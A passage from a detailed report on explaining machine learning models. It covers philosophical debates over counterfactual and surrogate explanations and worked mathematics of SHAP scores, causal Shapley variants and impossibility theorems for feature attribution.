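That last point is hard to reconcile with another passage in the same chapter. Páez argues there that these accounts can't explain a whole model because a model covers infinitely many pairs of inputs and outputs, which makes it more like a law of nature than a particular fact. The comparison seems right. The weights are particular numbers, but the function they define gives an output for every possible input, including inputs nobody has ever entered, which is what one needs to answer what-if questions about the model.

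Páez objects to the causal accounts on the grounds that the units of a network exchange numbers, not energy or momentum, so talk of signals and neurons is only an analogy. The electronics are causal, but he sees no way to match events in the circuits to steps in the calculation, and he concludes that there is "no genuine mechanism" to describe. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) takes the opposite view, that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract, and it classes these as causal and mechanistic. The disagreement depends partly on whether a mechanism has to be physical. Buijsman argues that an abstract function's output can depend on its input without the input being a cause, and this argument seems to apply equally well to the intermediate steps of a calculation.

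Páez finds it odd that Erasmus and colleagues didn't choose Woodward's theory, which needs no physical laws or mechanisms. They set it aside because Woodward wants explanations that are "deeper or more satisfying", and they think depth affects how good an explanation is, not whether it is one. In practice the two sides want similar things. Erasmus and colleagues agree that complexity can defeat understanding, and they define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. Páez also wants understanding, and cares little what the means of achieving it are called.

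### True enough and causal enough

Páez's own proposal begins by giving up factivity, the requirement that an explanation be true. People often understand things through falsehoods. A subway map changes the distances between stations and the positions of the tunnels, which helps passengers find their way more easily. An engineer who investigates a collapsed bridge with Newtonian physics relies on a theory that is, strictly speaking, false. The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls such representations "true enough". Surrogate models, which are simple models built to imitate complex ones, can't be wholly true either. Páez quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who points out that an explanation completely faithful to a model would be equal to the model, so nobody would need the original.

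Páez recommends small decision trees and short lists of rules. A decision tree is a series of questions about the input that leads to an output, so a user can follow a different branch to find a counterfactual. The tree also shows which features matter only in combination. The main example in his *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* is a tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from a random forest, a model that combines many trees. The forest classified patients as being at high or low risk of type II diabetes. The extracted tree was less accurate, but it showed that lower cholesterol together with less smoking had a large effect on a patient's classification.

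Two of his other examples fit less well. Jung and colleagues used 165,000 court cases to build a checklist for deciding whom to release before trial. The checklist used only two features, age and previous failures to appear in court, but did as well as random forests that used 64. Letham and colleagues built lists of rules for predicting strokes and compared them with opaque models built from the same data. Both the checklist and the rule lists replace an opaque model rather than imitate it. Two models can be right equally often but make mistakes about different people, so we may learn nothing from the checklist about how the forests treat a given defendant.

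Páez says a good surrogate is "causal enough" for its users to grasp how the parts depend on one another. Scientists may need a detailed map of causes, while other people may manage with a small tree that contains some spurious correlations. He leaves open what form these surrogates should take.

He also leaves it unclear whether the causes he means are in the model or in the world. Suppose a bank's model for predicting default relies on the number of reminder letters the bank has sent. A surrogate that showed only the real causes of default would leave out the letters, so it would not be faithful to the model.

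### When a simplification becomes deceptive

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that falsehoods can be useful and asks which ones are. The ideal gas law assumes that gas particles never interact. At low pressure and high temperature, their interactions have almost no effect on the relation between pressure, volume and temperature, so the law leaves out only what doesn't matter. By contrast, a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. This simplified the computation but attributed too much of the pollution to farms, so the assumption had to be dropped.

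The test Sullivan applies comes from the philosopher Michael Strevens. A simplification is acceptable if it distorts only what makes no difference to the thing one wants to explain. For a model b and a simpler model e that is meant to explain it, Sullivan offers two ways to make this exact:

map: e(x) = b(x) for every input x

elimination: b(X − Y) = b(X) for every set Y of features that e marks as irrelevant

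Here X is the full set of features, so elimination requires that the model give the same decision without the supposedly irrelevant ones. A weaker version requires only that a rule hold with some minimum probability. Sullivan thinks the weaker version could suit a developer looking for bugs, but not a person who wants the actual reason for a decision.

Leading methods do poorly on the map test. In one comparison that Sullivan cites, the best of them only approached 85% agreement with the model. Sullivan knew of no experiment on the elimination test, but the emergency lender example in the previous section shows how SHAP could fail it. SHAP gave one applicant a score of zero for both features, although changing either would have got her the loan. If removing a feature means entering a different value for it, these scores fail the elimination test.

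Sullivan's framework also requires people to decide what an explanation is for before they judge its distortions. This requirement applies directly to Páez's complaint about independent inputs.

### Linked in the world but separate in the model

According to Sullivan, a counterfactual method can ignore the links between features when its purpose is to help someone understand the model, especially if the model ignores those links too. It must account for them when the purpose is recourse, which means telling a person how to get a different decision. Beckers similarly separates explanations of a model from explanations that guide action. Together they supply a reply to step 2, although neither is responding to Páez.

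A formula from Beckers makes the difference concrete. A lender approves an application if

income + 5 × savings > 225,000

and in life an applicant's savings depend on her income and on an initial deposit:

savings = 0.3 × income + deposit

An invented applicant has an income of 50,000 and a deposit of 10,000. Her savings are 25,000 and her total is 175,000, so the lender refuses her. If someone changes only the income entry, it has to exceed 100,000 before the decision changes. If she gets a pay rise, her savings grow as well, so any income above 70,000 is enough.

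Both counterfactuals are true. The one about 100,000 describes the lender's formula, while the one about 70,000 describes what would happen in her life, and only the second needs the equation for savings. Step 1 requires a fully specified causal model, and the lender's formula is itself such a model, with two fields that anyone can fill in separately. The same is true of a trained network, however complicated. White and d'Avila Garcez point out that Woodward's theory requires direct causes to be independently changeable, so Páez counts as a defect something that Woodward's test requires.

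Steps 2 and 3 therefore fail when people use the counterfactual to explain the model, but they succeed when people take it as advice, because the applicant would overestimate what she needs by 30,000. Beckers says that independence obviously rarely holds in the world.

Páez could reply, as he says in *The Pragmatic Turn*, that people who tinker with inputs generalise on a very weak inductive basis, whereas true counterfactual reasoning draws on knowledge of how the model works. That is a fair description of these people, but steps 1 to 3 were supposed to show that something was wrong with the counterfactual, which can be true even if its reader could never have worked it out.

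### Analysis: reading the weights

One of Páez's grounds for giving up factivity is that nobody can verify a network's weights. He bases this claim on the known result that even a very large training set may not single out one setting of the weights. For instance, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections produces a network that behaves in exactly the same way. Páez infers that it is impossible to tell which of the many equivalent models generated an output.

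This doesn't follow. A researcher who has only the training data can't work out the weights, but the bank has them in a file that its computers read every time they process an application. Training could have produced other weights, but the bank can still look up the ones it did produce. If two networks differ only by a swap of hidden units, it doesn't matter which one the bank uses, because every counterfactual about the inputs is true of both or of neither.

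Applicants and journalists usually can't look, of course. What stops them is the bank's secrecy and not anything about neural networks.

In his earlier paper, Páez also appeals to the randomness that developers introduce when they select data, train a network and evaluate it. But training still produces a definite set of weights. Even if a model draws random numbers when it runs, its inputs determine how probable each output is, and Woodward's definition of a cause covers changes in probability. Páez himself says in *Axe the X in XAI*, while arguing against statistical explanations, that a trained network doesn't behave stochastically.

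Another of Páez's arguments against factivity is that many counterfactuals are impossible to check and can only be accepted as consequences of a theory or a causal model. This is plausible for counterfactuals about volcanic eruptions, but not for those about a machine learning model, which we can run again.

The model's owner therefore has access to a true description of it, and to true counterfactuals. As Páez points out, a person could still read every weight and have no idea how income affects the output. Erasmus and colleagues would agree, since they say that complexity threatens understanding. But this is a reason to simplify the true description rather than to doubt that one exists.

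### Surrogates and the same objection

Much of what Páez says against counterfactuals also applies to surrogate models. In the invented loan model, a bank with a threshold of 0.5 refuses only people who have both low income and low savings. Someone might imitate this model with a decision tree that has a single split. One such tree approves everyone with a high income, and another approves everyone with high savings. Each agrees with the bank's model on three of the four combinations. But the income tree implies that higher savings wouldn't help a refused applicant, and the savings tree implies the same about a higher income. Both implications are false, as running the bank's model would show.

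A tree with two questions would match this model exactly. A small tree is unlikely to match a large network exactly, and many small trees may come about equally close. Páez accepts this in his paper on toy surrogate models, where he says that equally accurate surrogates can use different features and that some may repeat spurious correlations from the original. He also concedes that surrogates don't supply the missing causal information by themselves, and calls them an initial step towards it. Sullivan adds that even a perfect match of outputs wouldn't be enough, because users want to know why the model produces its outputs, and a substitute might reach the same ones in another way.

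Páez can still claim one advantage for surrogates. He says local methods yield "piecemeal correlations", whereas a surrogate gives a general rule that covers inputs the user has never seen. This helps if the rule is right about those inputs. But by his own test, people show understanding when they answer what-if questions correctly, and someone who trusts the income tree will confidently get one wrong. Páez can accept a surrogate that misdescribes how the model calculates, as long as it isn't often wrong about what the model would return.

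### How many counterfactuals are enough

White and d'Avila Garcez agree with Páez that counterfactuals explain little on their own, but they don't doubt that the counterfactuals are genuine. They object that an equation is missing. They say nobody in physics would treat a few statements of what would have happened as a substitute for the governing equations. In their example, Mr Jones learns that he would have got his loan with a salary of $35,000, but he can't tell whether the model responded gradually to his salary or ignored it until it reached exactly that figure. He also doesn't learn how the causes interact. Like Buijsman, they take the demand for a general rule from Woodward.

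White and d'Avila Garcez's own method, CLEAR, fits an equation to the model's behaviour near one input, then compares the equation with counterfactuals found by running the model. In one example, a neural network gave a person a probability of 0.26 of earning more than $50,000. Changing the person's status to married raised this to 0.57, while the equation predicted 0.61, so CLEAR reports an error of 0.04. The equation is a surrogate for the model only in that small region, and the reported error helps users judge how far to trust it there. White and d'Avila Garcez are unsure whether SHAP could be adapted in the same way.

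An equation and a set of counterfactuals are less different than this contrast suggests. Woodward, in a passage that Beckers quotes, says that an explanation must let us see what difference it would have made if the factors it cites had been different in various ways. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and our refused applicant learns one counterfactual, that a high income would have been enough. If she also learns that high savings would have been enough, and that both together would have been, she knows the model's decision for every possible input and can see that either one is enough. So the fault may lie in having too few counterfactuals. This conclusion is the report's own analysis, based on Woodward's premise.

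Nobody could take in a list of all the possible inputs to a larger model, so a person needs a rule that condenses that list. Páez accepts that developers can find such a rule by collecting the results of many local tests and inferring which features drive the outputs, though he thinks a global surrogate does this more systematically. His concession implies that local methods and surrogates differ only in degree.

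Even the complete list wouldn't answer every "why" question. It would show why the model refused this applicant and approved her neighbour, but not how the network combines income with savings or why its training led it to do so. De Regt's student needs to know about the greenhouse effect, and the nearest equivalent in a network is the computation between input and output, which researchers can find only by examining the network's internals. An applicant may not care about any of that. But if she has only one or two counterfactuals, or a list of scores without alternative values, she can't tell what the model would do with most other applications, including the one she might send next year.

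## Mathematical analysis: how data and model mix in one score

A SHAP score depends on both the model and the data that supply values for unknown features. An applicant's income can therefore get different scores under the same model when the replacement values come from different people, and the same score under models that treat income quite differently. Someone who sees only the score can't tell how much of it is due to the model and how much to the data.

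### Two ways to fill in a missing feature

The two main kinds of SHAP score use the same Shapley formula. They differ only in v(S), the average output when the features in S keep the applicant's values:

interventional: v(S) = E[f(xₛ, R)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | Xₛ = xₛ]

In the first line, R is the other features of a random past case, regardless of xₛ. In the second, X is a random past case that matches the applicant on every feature in S. If we know only that she has a low income, the interventional version fills in her savings from any random past applicant, while the conditional version fills them in from a random past applicant who also had a low income.

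A small invented example shows how much this matters. A model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂. Both features are 0 or 1, each is 1 in half of the cases, and they agree in 90% of cases. For the input (1, 1) the output is 1, and the average output is 0.5. The two versions of v are:

| | Nothing known | Only x₁ known | Only x₂ known | Both known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Interventional** | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
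| **Conditional** | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

Only the third column differs. When we know that x₂ is 1 and nothing else, the interventional version draws x₁ from all the data, and half of those values are 1. The conditional version draws x₁ from the cases where x₂ is 1, and 90% of those values are 1. The interventional scores are

φ(x₁) = ½ (1 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 0.5) = 0.5

φ(x₂) = ½ (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0

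and the conditional scores are

φ(x₁) = ½ (1 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 0.9) = 0.3

φ(x₂) = ½ (0.9 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.2

x₂ gets two-fifths of the credit even though the model does not use it, so all of that credit comes from the data. If the features agree in a share p of cases, the conditional score for x₂ is ½ (p − ½), which is zero when the features are unrelated and 0.25 when they always agree. Janzing and colleagues based their proof about ignored features on the case where the two features always agree.

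Conditional scores also depend on which features the analyst lists. Listing x₂, which the model ignores, cuts the score of x₁, the feature it uses, from 0.5 to 0.3. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model that used age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict death within five years. They then added body mass index, which the model did not use, to the list of features to explain. Its interventional scores were zero, but its conditional scores were not, and the conditional scores of the other features shrank.

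### The effect of the reference distribution

Interventional scores are zero for a feature that the model ignores, but they also depend on the data. For the model that outputs x₁, if x₁ is 1 in 90% of cases instead of half, the average output rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The interventional score of x₁ at the input (1, 1) then falls from 0.5 to 0.1, even though the model and the input are unchanged.

For linear models there is a simple formula. If the model multiplies a feature by a weight β, and the feature's average in the reference distribution is μ, then its interventional score is

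φ = β (x − μ)

The score combines a weight from the model with an average from the data. A score of 0.1 could come from a weight of 1 and a gap of 0.1, or from a weight of 0.2 and a gap of 0.5. Changing the feature from 1 to 0 would lower the output by 1 in the first case and by 0.2 in the second. A person who also knew x and μ, and knew that the model was linear, could recover the weight by dividing the score by the gap. Knowing x and μ wouldn't be enough if the model were non-linear.

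This matters to Alex, the applicant who suspects that race caused his refusal. Suppose the model subtracts a fixed amount from its output for everyone of his race. If nine in ten people in the reference distribution share his race, his score for race is a tenth of that deduction. If all of them do, the score is zero, however large the deduction is.

Sarpong and Commey list a third value function, which takes its replacement values from a single reference case. An interventional score is the average of these single-reference scores over the reference distribution. In the example, x₁ scores 1 against a reference case where x₁ is 0, and it scores 0 against one where x₁ is already 1. The average is therefore the share of reference cases where x₁ is 0, which is why the score falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

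Choosing a reference distribution means choosing a comparison. In the first invented loan model, an applicant with low income and low savings scored −0.25 for income and −0.15 for savings against a pool in which all four combinations were equally common. Against people with low incomes and high savings, she scores 0 for income and −0.40 for savings, because she differs from them only in her savings. Both pairs of scores are correct for their own comparison. A refused applicant might prefer to be compared with people whom the bank approved. Bucur's *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values* mentions a method by David Watson that shifts the reference distribution to allow this kind of question. Readers can't tell which comparison a score is based on unless they know the reference, and Sarpong and Commey want every study that reports such scores to report it as well.

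The scores can also depend on which model output they explain. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) points out that a single logistic model can return log odds, a probability or a decision, and asks whether the scores for the three outputs are consistent.

### Models that agree on all the data

Now let x₁ and x₂ always agree, with each equal to 1 in half of the cases. Compare three models: one outputs x₁, another outputs x₂, and the third outputs their average. All three return 1 for (1, 1) and 0 for (0, 0), so they agree on every case that ever occurs. At (1, 1) their scores for x₁ and x₂ are:

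| Model | Conditional scores | Interventional scores | Output at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.5 and 0 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0 and 0.5 | 0 |
| (x₁ + x₂) / 2 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.5 |

The conditional scores have to be the same, because they average only over cases that occur. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, show that this holds for any models that agree on the data. The interventional scores tell the three models apart, but only because SHAP has run them on (1, 0) or (0, 1), which never occur. (The third row also corrects a claim by Sarpong and Commey, who say that the two kinds of score differ whenever features are dependent. They can coincide.)

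A model's outputs for inputs that never occur can be almost anything. The model 11x₁ − 10x₂ also returns 1 for (1, 1) and 0 for (0, 0), but its interventional scores at (1, 1) are 5.5 and −5. Frye and colleagues describe the general method, which is to add to the model any quantity that is always zero in the data, such as 10(x₁ − x₂). The model's output stays the same for every real case, but the interventional scores can change by any amount.

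These scores are not necessarily arbitrary, because the models differ on inputs that the data never contained, and a person who edits one entry on a form may well create such an input. For example, if every past applicant had filled in fields x₁ and x₂ identically, changing only x₂ would alter the output of two of the three models.

### The dispute over replacement values

Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP with conditional averages. Because these are hard to compute, they assumed that the features were independent and used interventional averages as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional averages are the right concept, because explaining an algorithm means describing interventions on its inputs. They wrote partly to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional averages.

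They also ran experiments, which are less persuasive than the argument. They compared both kinds of score with β (x − μ), which they treated as the correct answer, using linear models of simulated data and of smartphone motion data, with 1,000 runs for each set-up. The interventional scores came closer, but the interventional score of a linear model equals β (x − μ) by definition, so the result could hardly have favoured the other scores, apart from sampling error. It supports interventional scores only for someone who already accepts that a score should measure β (x − μ).

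Frye and colleagues take the opposite side. They argue that the interventional average includes outputs that may be meaningless, because a model has learned nothing about inputs unlike its training data. In their example, replacing some pixels in an image of a handwritten digit with pixels from other digits produces a jumble that no one would have written.

Their best evidence comes from synthetic data with 10,000 cases of 20 features each. In a normal case, all 20 values are close to 0 or all are close to 1. In the 1% of cases that are outliers, the first five values are close to 0 and the other fifteen are close to 1, or the reverse. They trained a model that detected the outliers perfectly and counted an explanation as wrong unless the first five features had the five highest scores. A quarter of the interventional explanations were wrong when the data had very little noise, and two-thirds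 were wrong at the highest noise level. Conditional scores had a far lower error rate.

This happens because the interventional calculation combines values from different cases, and mixing a normal case near 0 with a normal case near 1 produces an outlier. The calculation therefore compares the real outlier partly with artificial ones. The same could happen with any model whose output depends on how features fit together, such as one that detects fraud from inconsistencies in application forms.

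Their other main experiment is harder to interpret. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people. Its interventional score for sex was zero, while its conditional scores were similar to those of the original. Frye and colleagues conclude that interventional scores can hide a model's dependence on a sensitive feature.

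But the zero correctly shows that if a woman changed only the entry for sex, the second network's output would stay the same. The conditional score shows whether knowing someone's sex helps to predict that output, which it does because sex is correlated with other features that the network still uses. A regulator might want to know both whether a network uses the entry for sex and whether it gets the same information from the rest of the form, but conditional scores can't distinguish the two. Some researchers want a score to credit features that the model doesn't use directly, while others find such credit paradoxical. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* calls this disagreement the indirect influence debate.

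### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and conditional scores depends on the goal. They recommend interventional scores for being "true to the model" and conditional scores for being "true to the data", and they give an experiment for each.

For the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from the website LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by score, replaced up to ten of them one after another with the average value, and measured how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The log odds fell much further with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one.

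The formula also leads us to expect this result, because a logistic regression is linear in the log odds, and replacing one feature with its average changes a linear output by exactly −β (x − μ). In a linear model, an interventional score therefore has a counterfactual meaning. It shows how much the applicant's output would change if her entry were average and her other entries stayed the same. A conditional score lacks this meaning because it may be nonzero for an entry that has no effect on the output when she changes it.

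For the second experiment, they took gene activity data from patients with leukaemia, picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random, and defined an artificial drug response as the sum of those 40 genes' activity plus noise. They predicted the response with a Lasso, a linear model that tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. Ranking the genes by conditional score recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional score. This makes sense because the Lasso may have used the wrong gene from a group, and conditional scores also give credit to the genes correlated with it.

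However, Chen and colleagues got a similar improvement without conditional scores. They kept the interventional scores and switched to an Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting it took seconds, while the preparation for the conditional scores took six hours on a laptop.

That difference in time reflects the main difficulty with conditional scores, which is estimating how the missing features are distributed for every possible set of known ones. Few datasets contain enough matching cases for this. Chen and colleagues assumed that the features followed a normal distribution, and Frye and colleagues trained neural networks to fill the gaps. Either way, the score depends on an estimated distribution as well as on the model and the data, and errors in that estimate become errors in the explanation. Interventional scores avoid this work but rely on the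 model's outputs for unrealistic inputs. If the features are independent, neither problem arises and the two kinds of score agree.

When a model is good, its conditional scores are "true to the data" in that they show how much each feature helps to predict the outcome, but they don't show what causes it. Frye and colleagues trained a model to predict whether people had taken LSD from whether they had taken ten other drugs. They also trained 1,024 separate models, one for each subset of the ten drugs, and calculated how much accuracy each drug added on average. The results matched the conditional scores of the original model.

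### Adding knowledge of causes

Neither kind of score uses information about how the features affect each other, though several researchers have tried to add it. In the example of the model that outputs x₁, the features agree in 90% of cases. This could be because x₁ causes x₂, x₂ causes x₁, or something else causes both.

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, keep the conditional averages but change the order in which features become known. They use only orders in which known causes come before their effects. If x₂ causes x₁, then x₂ always comes first, and the scores are

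φ(x₂) = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4

φ(x₁) = 1 − 0.9 = 0.1

*Causal Shapley Values* keeps all the orders and changes the averages instead. It defines v(S) as the average output if someone set the features in S to the applicant's values in the real world, and the other features then responded as they would in life. If x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ to 1 makes x₁ equal to 1 in 90% of cases. If x₁ causes x₂, or if something else causes both, setting x₂ leaves x₁ as it was. For the input (1, 1), the scores for x₁ and x₂ come out as follows:

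| Why the features agree | Interventional | Conditional | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ causes x₂ | 0.5 and 0 | 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 |
| x₂ causes x₁ | 0.5 and 0 | 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.1 and 0.4 | 0.3 and 0.2 |
| Something else causes both | 0.5 and 0 | 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.5 and 0 |

Bucur, who co-wrote *Causal Shapley Values*, shows the same pattern for a linear model. The model and data are identical in all three rows, so the differences in the last two columns come entirely from the analyst's beliefs about causes. Causal knowledge therefore adds another influence on the score and doesn't separate the model's effect from the data's.

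*Causal Shapley Values* partly separates the effects of data and model by splitting each score into a direct and an indirect part. The direct part is the change in output when a feature takes the applicant's value and the unknown features keep the distribution they had. The indirect part comes from changes in those other features. When x₂ causes x₁, the 0.2 for x₂ is entirely indirect, which is correct because the model doesn't use x₂. But even the direct part doesn't measure the model alone. For x₁ it is 0.3, not 0.5, because the scores must still add up to the same total, and any credit x₂ gets for its influence on x₁ is subtracted from the credit for x₁.

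An experiment on census income data in *Asymmetric Shapley values* shows how the choice of order can change a feature's score. Sex had a fairly small ordinary score, but it had the largest score of all when age, sex, race and native country were placed before features such as education and marital status. Sex predicts income well when nothing else is known, but adds little once we know a person's marital status and job.

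The other experiment reverses the order to look for discrimination in college admissions. Frye, Rowat and Feige simulated an admissions process in which men did better only because more women applied to the more competitive department. In a second process, men were also twice as likely as women to have a referral that the records left out. The admissions gap was much the same in both, with 64% of men and 36% of women admitted in the second. The researchers treated department choice as a legitimate influence, so they placed department before gender. The score for gender then measured what gender added once the department was known. It was close to zero for a model of the first process and clearly positive for a model of the second.

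The two experiments put the sensitive feature at opposite ends of the order, and both choices were reasonable for their purpose. The order determines what the score measures, so a lender could also choose the order that makes its model look best. Frye, Rowat and Feige advise users to have an expert check any causal information before using it.

The order can also matter too much. *Causal Shapley Values* gives the example of a model that returns 1 when exactly one of two unrelated features is 1. When the output is 1, each feature gets a score of 0.25. If the analyst declares that the first feature comes before the second, even though the first has no effect on the second, the asymmetric scores become 0 and 0.5. Causal scores don't change, because a link of zero strength has no effect on their averages.

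The main example of causal scores uses a model that predicts bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. On one day in October and one in December 2012, the temperature was about 13°C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Interventional scores attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature. Causal scores also attributed them to the season, which affects the temperature, and so distinguished a cool autumn day from a mild winter day. *Causal Shapley Values* argues for the second explanation because it fits psychological theories of how people assign causes, but leaves testing this with users to future studies. Interventional scores are still the right ones for explaining how the model uses its temperature input.

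These methods need less than a complete causal model. *shapr* (2025) describes software in which the user supplies a partial order of causes. For causal scores, the user must also state which groups of features are correlated because of a hidden common cause. A bank, for example, would have to decide whether income affects savings or whether something like age or family wealth affects both, which usually can't be determined from the data alone.

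### When a good predictor looks protective

A score may get the direction of a relation wrong as well as its size. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. In their simplified equation,

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrate + 40 × diabetes + noise

where diabetes is 1 for the 15% of patients who have it and 0 for the rest, and carbohydrate is the amount eaten at breakfast, with an average of 60. Breakfast has no effect on diabetes. But it helps a doctor to interpret the test, because a large breakfast can account for a high reading. Their formula for the probability of diabetes implies that a patient with a glucose reading of 125 almost certainly has diabetes after a breakfast with 20 units of carbohydrate (96%), and almost certainly doesn't after one with 60 (4%).

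High carbohydrate values therefore get negative scores, as if a big breakfast protected people from diabetes. This is collider bias, in which two unrelated causes (breakfast and diabetes) of a common effect (glucose) appear related once we hold that effect fixed. Unlike the unrelated features in the earlier examples, carbohydrate is one that a good model should use.

Martin and Haufe remove the bias by changing how they treat the other features, which they call the context. They define the importance of a feature X for an outcome Y in a context S as

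E[Y | X, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

and average this over all contexts with the usual Shapley weights. As before, "do" marks values that someone has set. If a doctor set the patient's glucose with an infusion, the reading would no longer reveal anything about breakfast or diabetes, so knowing one would tell us nothing about the other. Carbohydrate then scores zero, and the information about breakfast counts only towards the score for glucose.

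They tested this on 3,000 random linear causal models with eight features each, measuring how the importance of one feature changed when they added a second as context. When the second feature was mainly a common effect, observing it usually changed the first feature's importance greatly, but setting its value made almost no difference. In a more realistic simulation of diabetes, a high body mass index appeared to lower the risk under ordinary scores, while cc-Shapley scores showed the expected increase.

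They also applied the method to real measurements of eight proteins, and the cc-Shapley scores stayed closer to what each protein showed on its own. This is encouraging but weaker evidence, because nobody knows the correct scores for these data. The method also requires a causal graph, a map of which variables affect which. Researchers have one for these proteins but rarely for borrowers.

Cc-Shapley scores show which measurements are evidence of the outcome, without the false associations that common effects create. They don't describe any particular model. If a model lowers its estimate after a large breakfast, an interventional score that shows this describes the model correctly, and a developer who removed this behavior would make the predictions worse. Cc-Shapley scores also don't show what to change to improve the outcome. Glucose scores highly because it reveals diabetes, but in this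 example lowering a patient's glucose wouldn't cure the disease.

### Scores for effects in the world

People who want to know what to change need the effect of each feature on the outcome itself. *FADO* estimates this directly, as

E[Y | do(Xᵢ = +1)] − E[Y | do(Xᵢ = −1)]

where +1 and −1 are one standard deviation above and below the feature's average. The method is a neural network trained on a large number of synthetic tables. Their creators generated each table from a known causal model and could therefore calculate the true effects. Given a new table, the network estimates the effects of all the features at once, without a causal graph and without any loan model to explain.

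In tests on eight settings, each with 500 new synthetic causal models, FADO's estimates had correlations of 0.79 to 0.98 with the true effects. The correlations for SHAP scores were 0.34 to 0.64, and in every setting the plain correlation between each feature and the outcome did at least as well as SHAP. FADO had been trained on similar synthetic models, which may have helped it. SHAP wasn't designed to estimate these effects, but people use it that way when they read its scores as advice about the world.

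*FADO* also reports that three versions of SHAP gave very similar results. This doesn't settle the dispute between interventional and conditional scores, because two of the three use interventional averages, and Frye and colleagues had found that the third, a fast version for decision trees, behaves much more like an interventional score than a conditional one. *FADO* makes a stronger theoretical point, that an interventional score describes interventions in the world only if no feature affects any other, a condition that income and savings don't meet.

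FADO cannot distinguish between causal models that produce exactly the same data. Its network can only average over them in proportion to how common they were in its training. FADO's weakest results came from settings with such models.

In a marketing experiment, FADO's estimates were far from the true effects. A retailer sent e-mails to randomly chosen customers, so the true effect of an e-mail on visits to its website was known to be 0.22 on FADO's scale. FADO estimated −0.01. The researchers also added a feature that was a copy of the outcome with some noise. This feature could not have affected anyone's visits, but FADO estimated its effect as 1.03. SHAP ranked the same feature first, which was correct for SHAP because the model it was explaining relied almost entirely on that feature.

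## Mathematical proofs about predicting changes from scores

Someone who sees a score of +3 for a feature may want to know what the model would return if the feature were higher. Two invented models show why the score doesn't settle this. Each has a single feature, x, which is 0, 1 or 2 equally often:

| | Output at x = 0 | Output at x = 1 | Output at x = 2 | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
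| **Model A** | 0 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| **Model B** | −4 | 6 | 7 | 3 |

With only one feature, a SHAP score is the output minus the average output. At x = 1, both models return 6, and x has a score of +3 in both. Yet raising x to 2 lowers model A's output by 3 and raises model B's by 1.

Many other models would give the same output and score. An output of 6 and a score of +3 fix the average at 3, so the outputs at 0 and 2 can be any two numbers that add up to 3. For example, a third model could return 1,006 at x = 2 and −1,003 at x = 0. A reader can infer only that some other value of x gives an output below 6, since otherwise 6 would not be above the average. That value might be higher or lower than 1.

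Conditional and interventional scores are the same when a model has one feature, so choosing between them doesn't help. Knowing the reference distribution doesn't help either, because it is the same for both models.

### Reading a score as a test

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) turns this kind of example into a general result. It treats reading a score as a hypothesis test, like deciding from a blood sample whether a patient is ill. In our example, the reader uses the score to decide whether raising x to 2 would raise the output.

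Let h(s) be the probability that the reader answers "yes" after seeing the score s. Two numbers measure how good the reader's rule is:

sensitivity = the lowest probability of a correct answer among models where the output rises

specificity = the lowest probability of a correct answer among models where it doesn't

A reader who ignores the score and says "yes" with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, which add up to 1. A perfect rule would reach 2. Now consider a reader who does use the score. Models A and B both give +3, so the reader says "yes" with probability h(3) in both cases. This is correct for B with probability h(3) and correct for A with probability 1 − h(3). Whatever rule the reader follows, then,

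sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

for any collection of models that includes both A and B. The reader does no better than someone who guesses at random.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this bound holds for a wide range of questions about how a model behaves near an input. Their theorem places two conditions on the scoring method and one on the collection of models.

The method must be complete, which means that the scores add up to the gap between the output and some reference output. It must also be linear. If a model simply adds up separate functions of its features, the method must give each feature the score that its own function would get alone. Interventional SHAP scores meet both conditions. So does Integrated Gradients, a method that starts from a baseline input, such as a black image, and averages the gradient along the straight line from there to the actual input. For a single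 feature with baseline x₀, its score works out as

φ = f(x) − f(x₀)

which depends on the model's output at only two points, neither of which is the input that the reader is asking about.

The collection of models must be moderately rich. In particular, one must be able to change a model's behavior far from an input without changing it nearby. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but linear models don't, because their behavior near one point determines their behavior everywhere. A reader can therefore sometimes recover a linear model's weights from its scores.

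### Why the proof works

The proof uses the fact that a complete score depends on the model's average output, and therefore on its behavior across the whole reference distribution, while the reader wants to know about its behavior in a small region around one input.

Suppose that x can be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely, and that an applicant has x = 0.5 and an output of 6. Draw a short straight line through that point, from x = 0.4 to x = 0.6. It can slope up or down, and either way the average output along it is 6. Now set the output everywhere else to 2.25. The overall average is

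0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2.25 = 3

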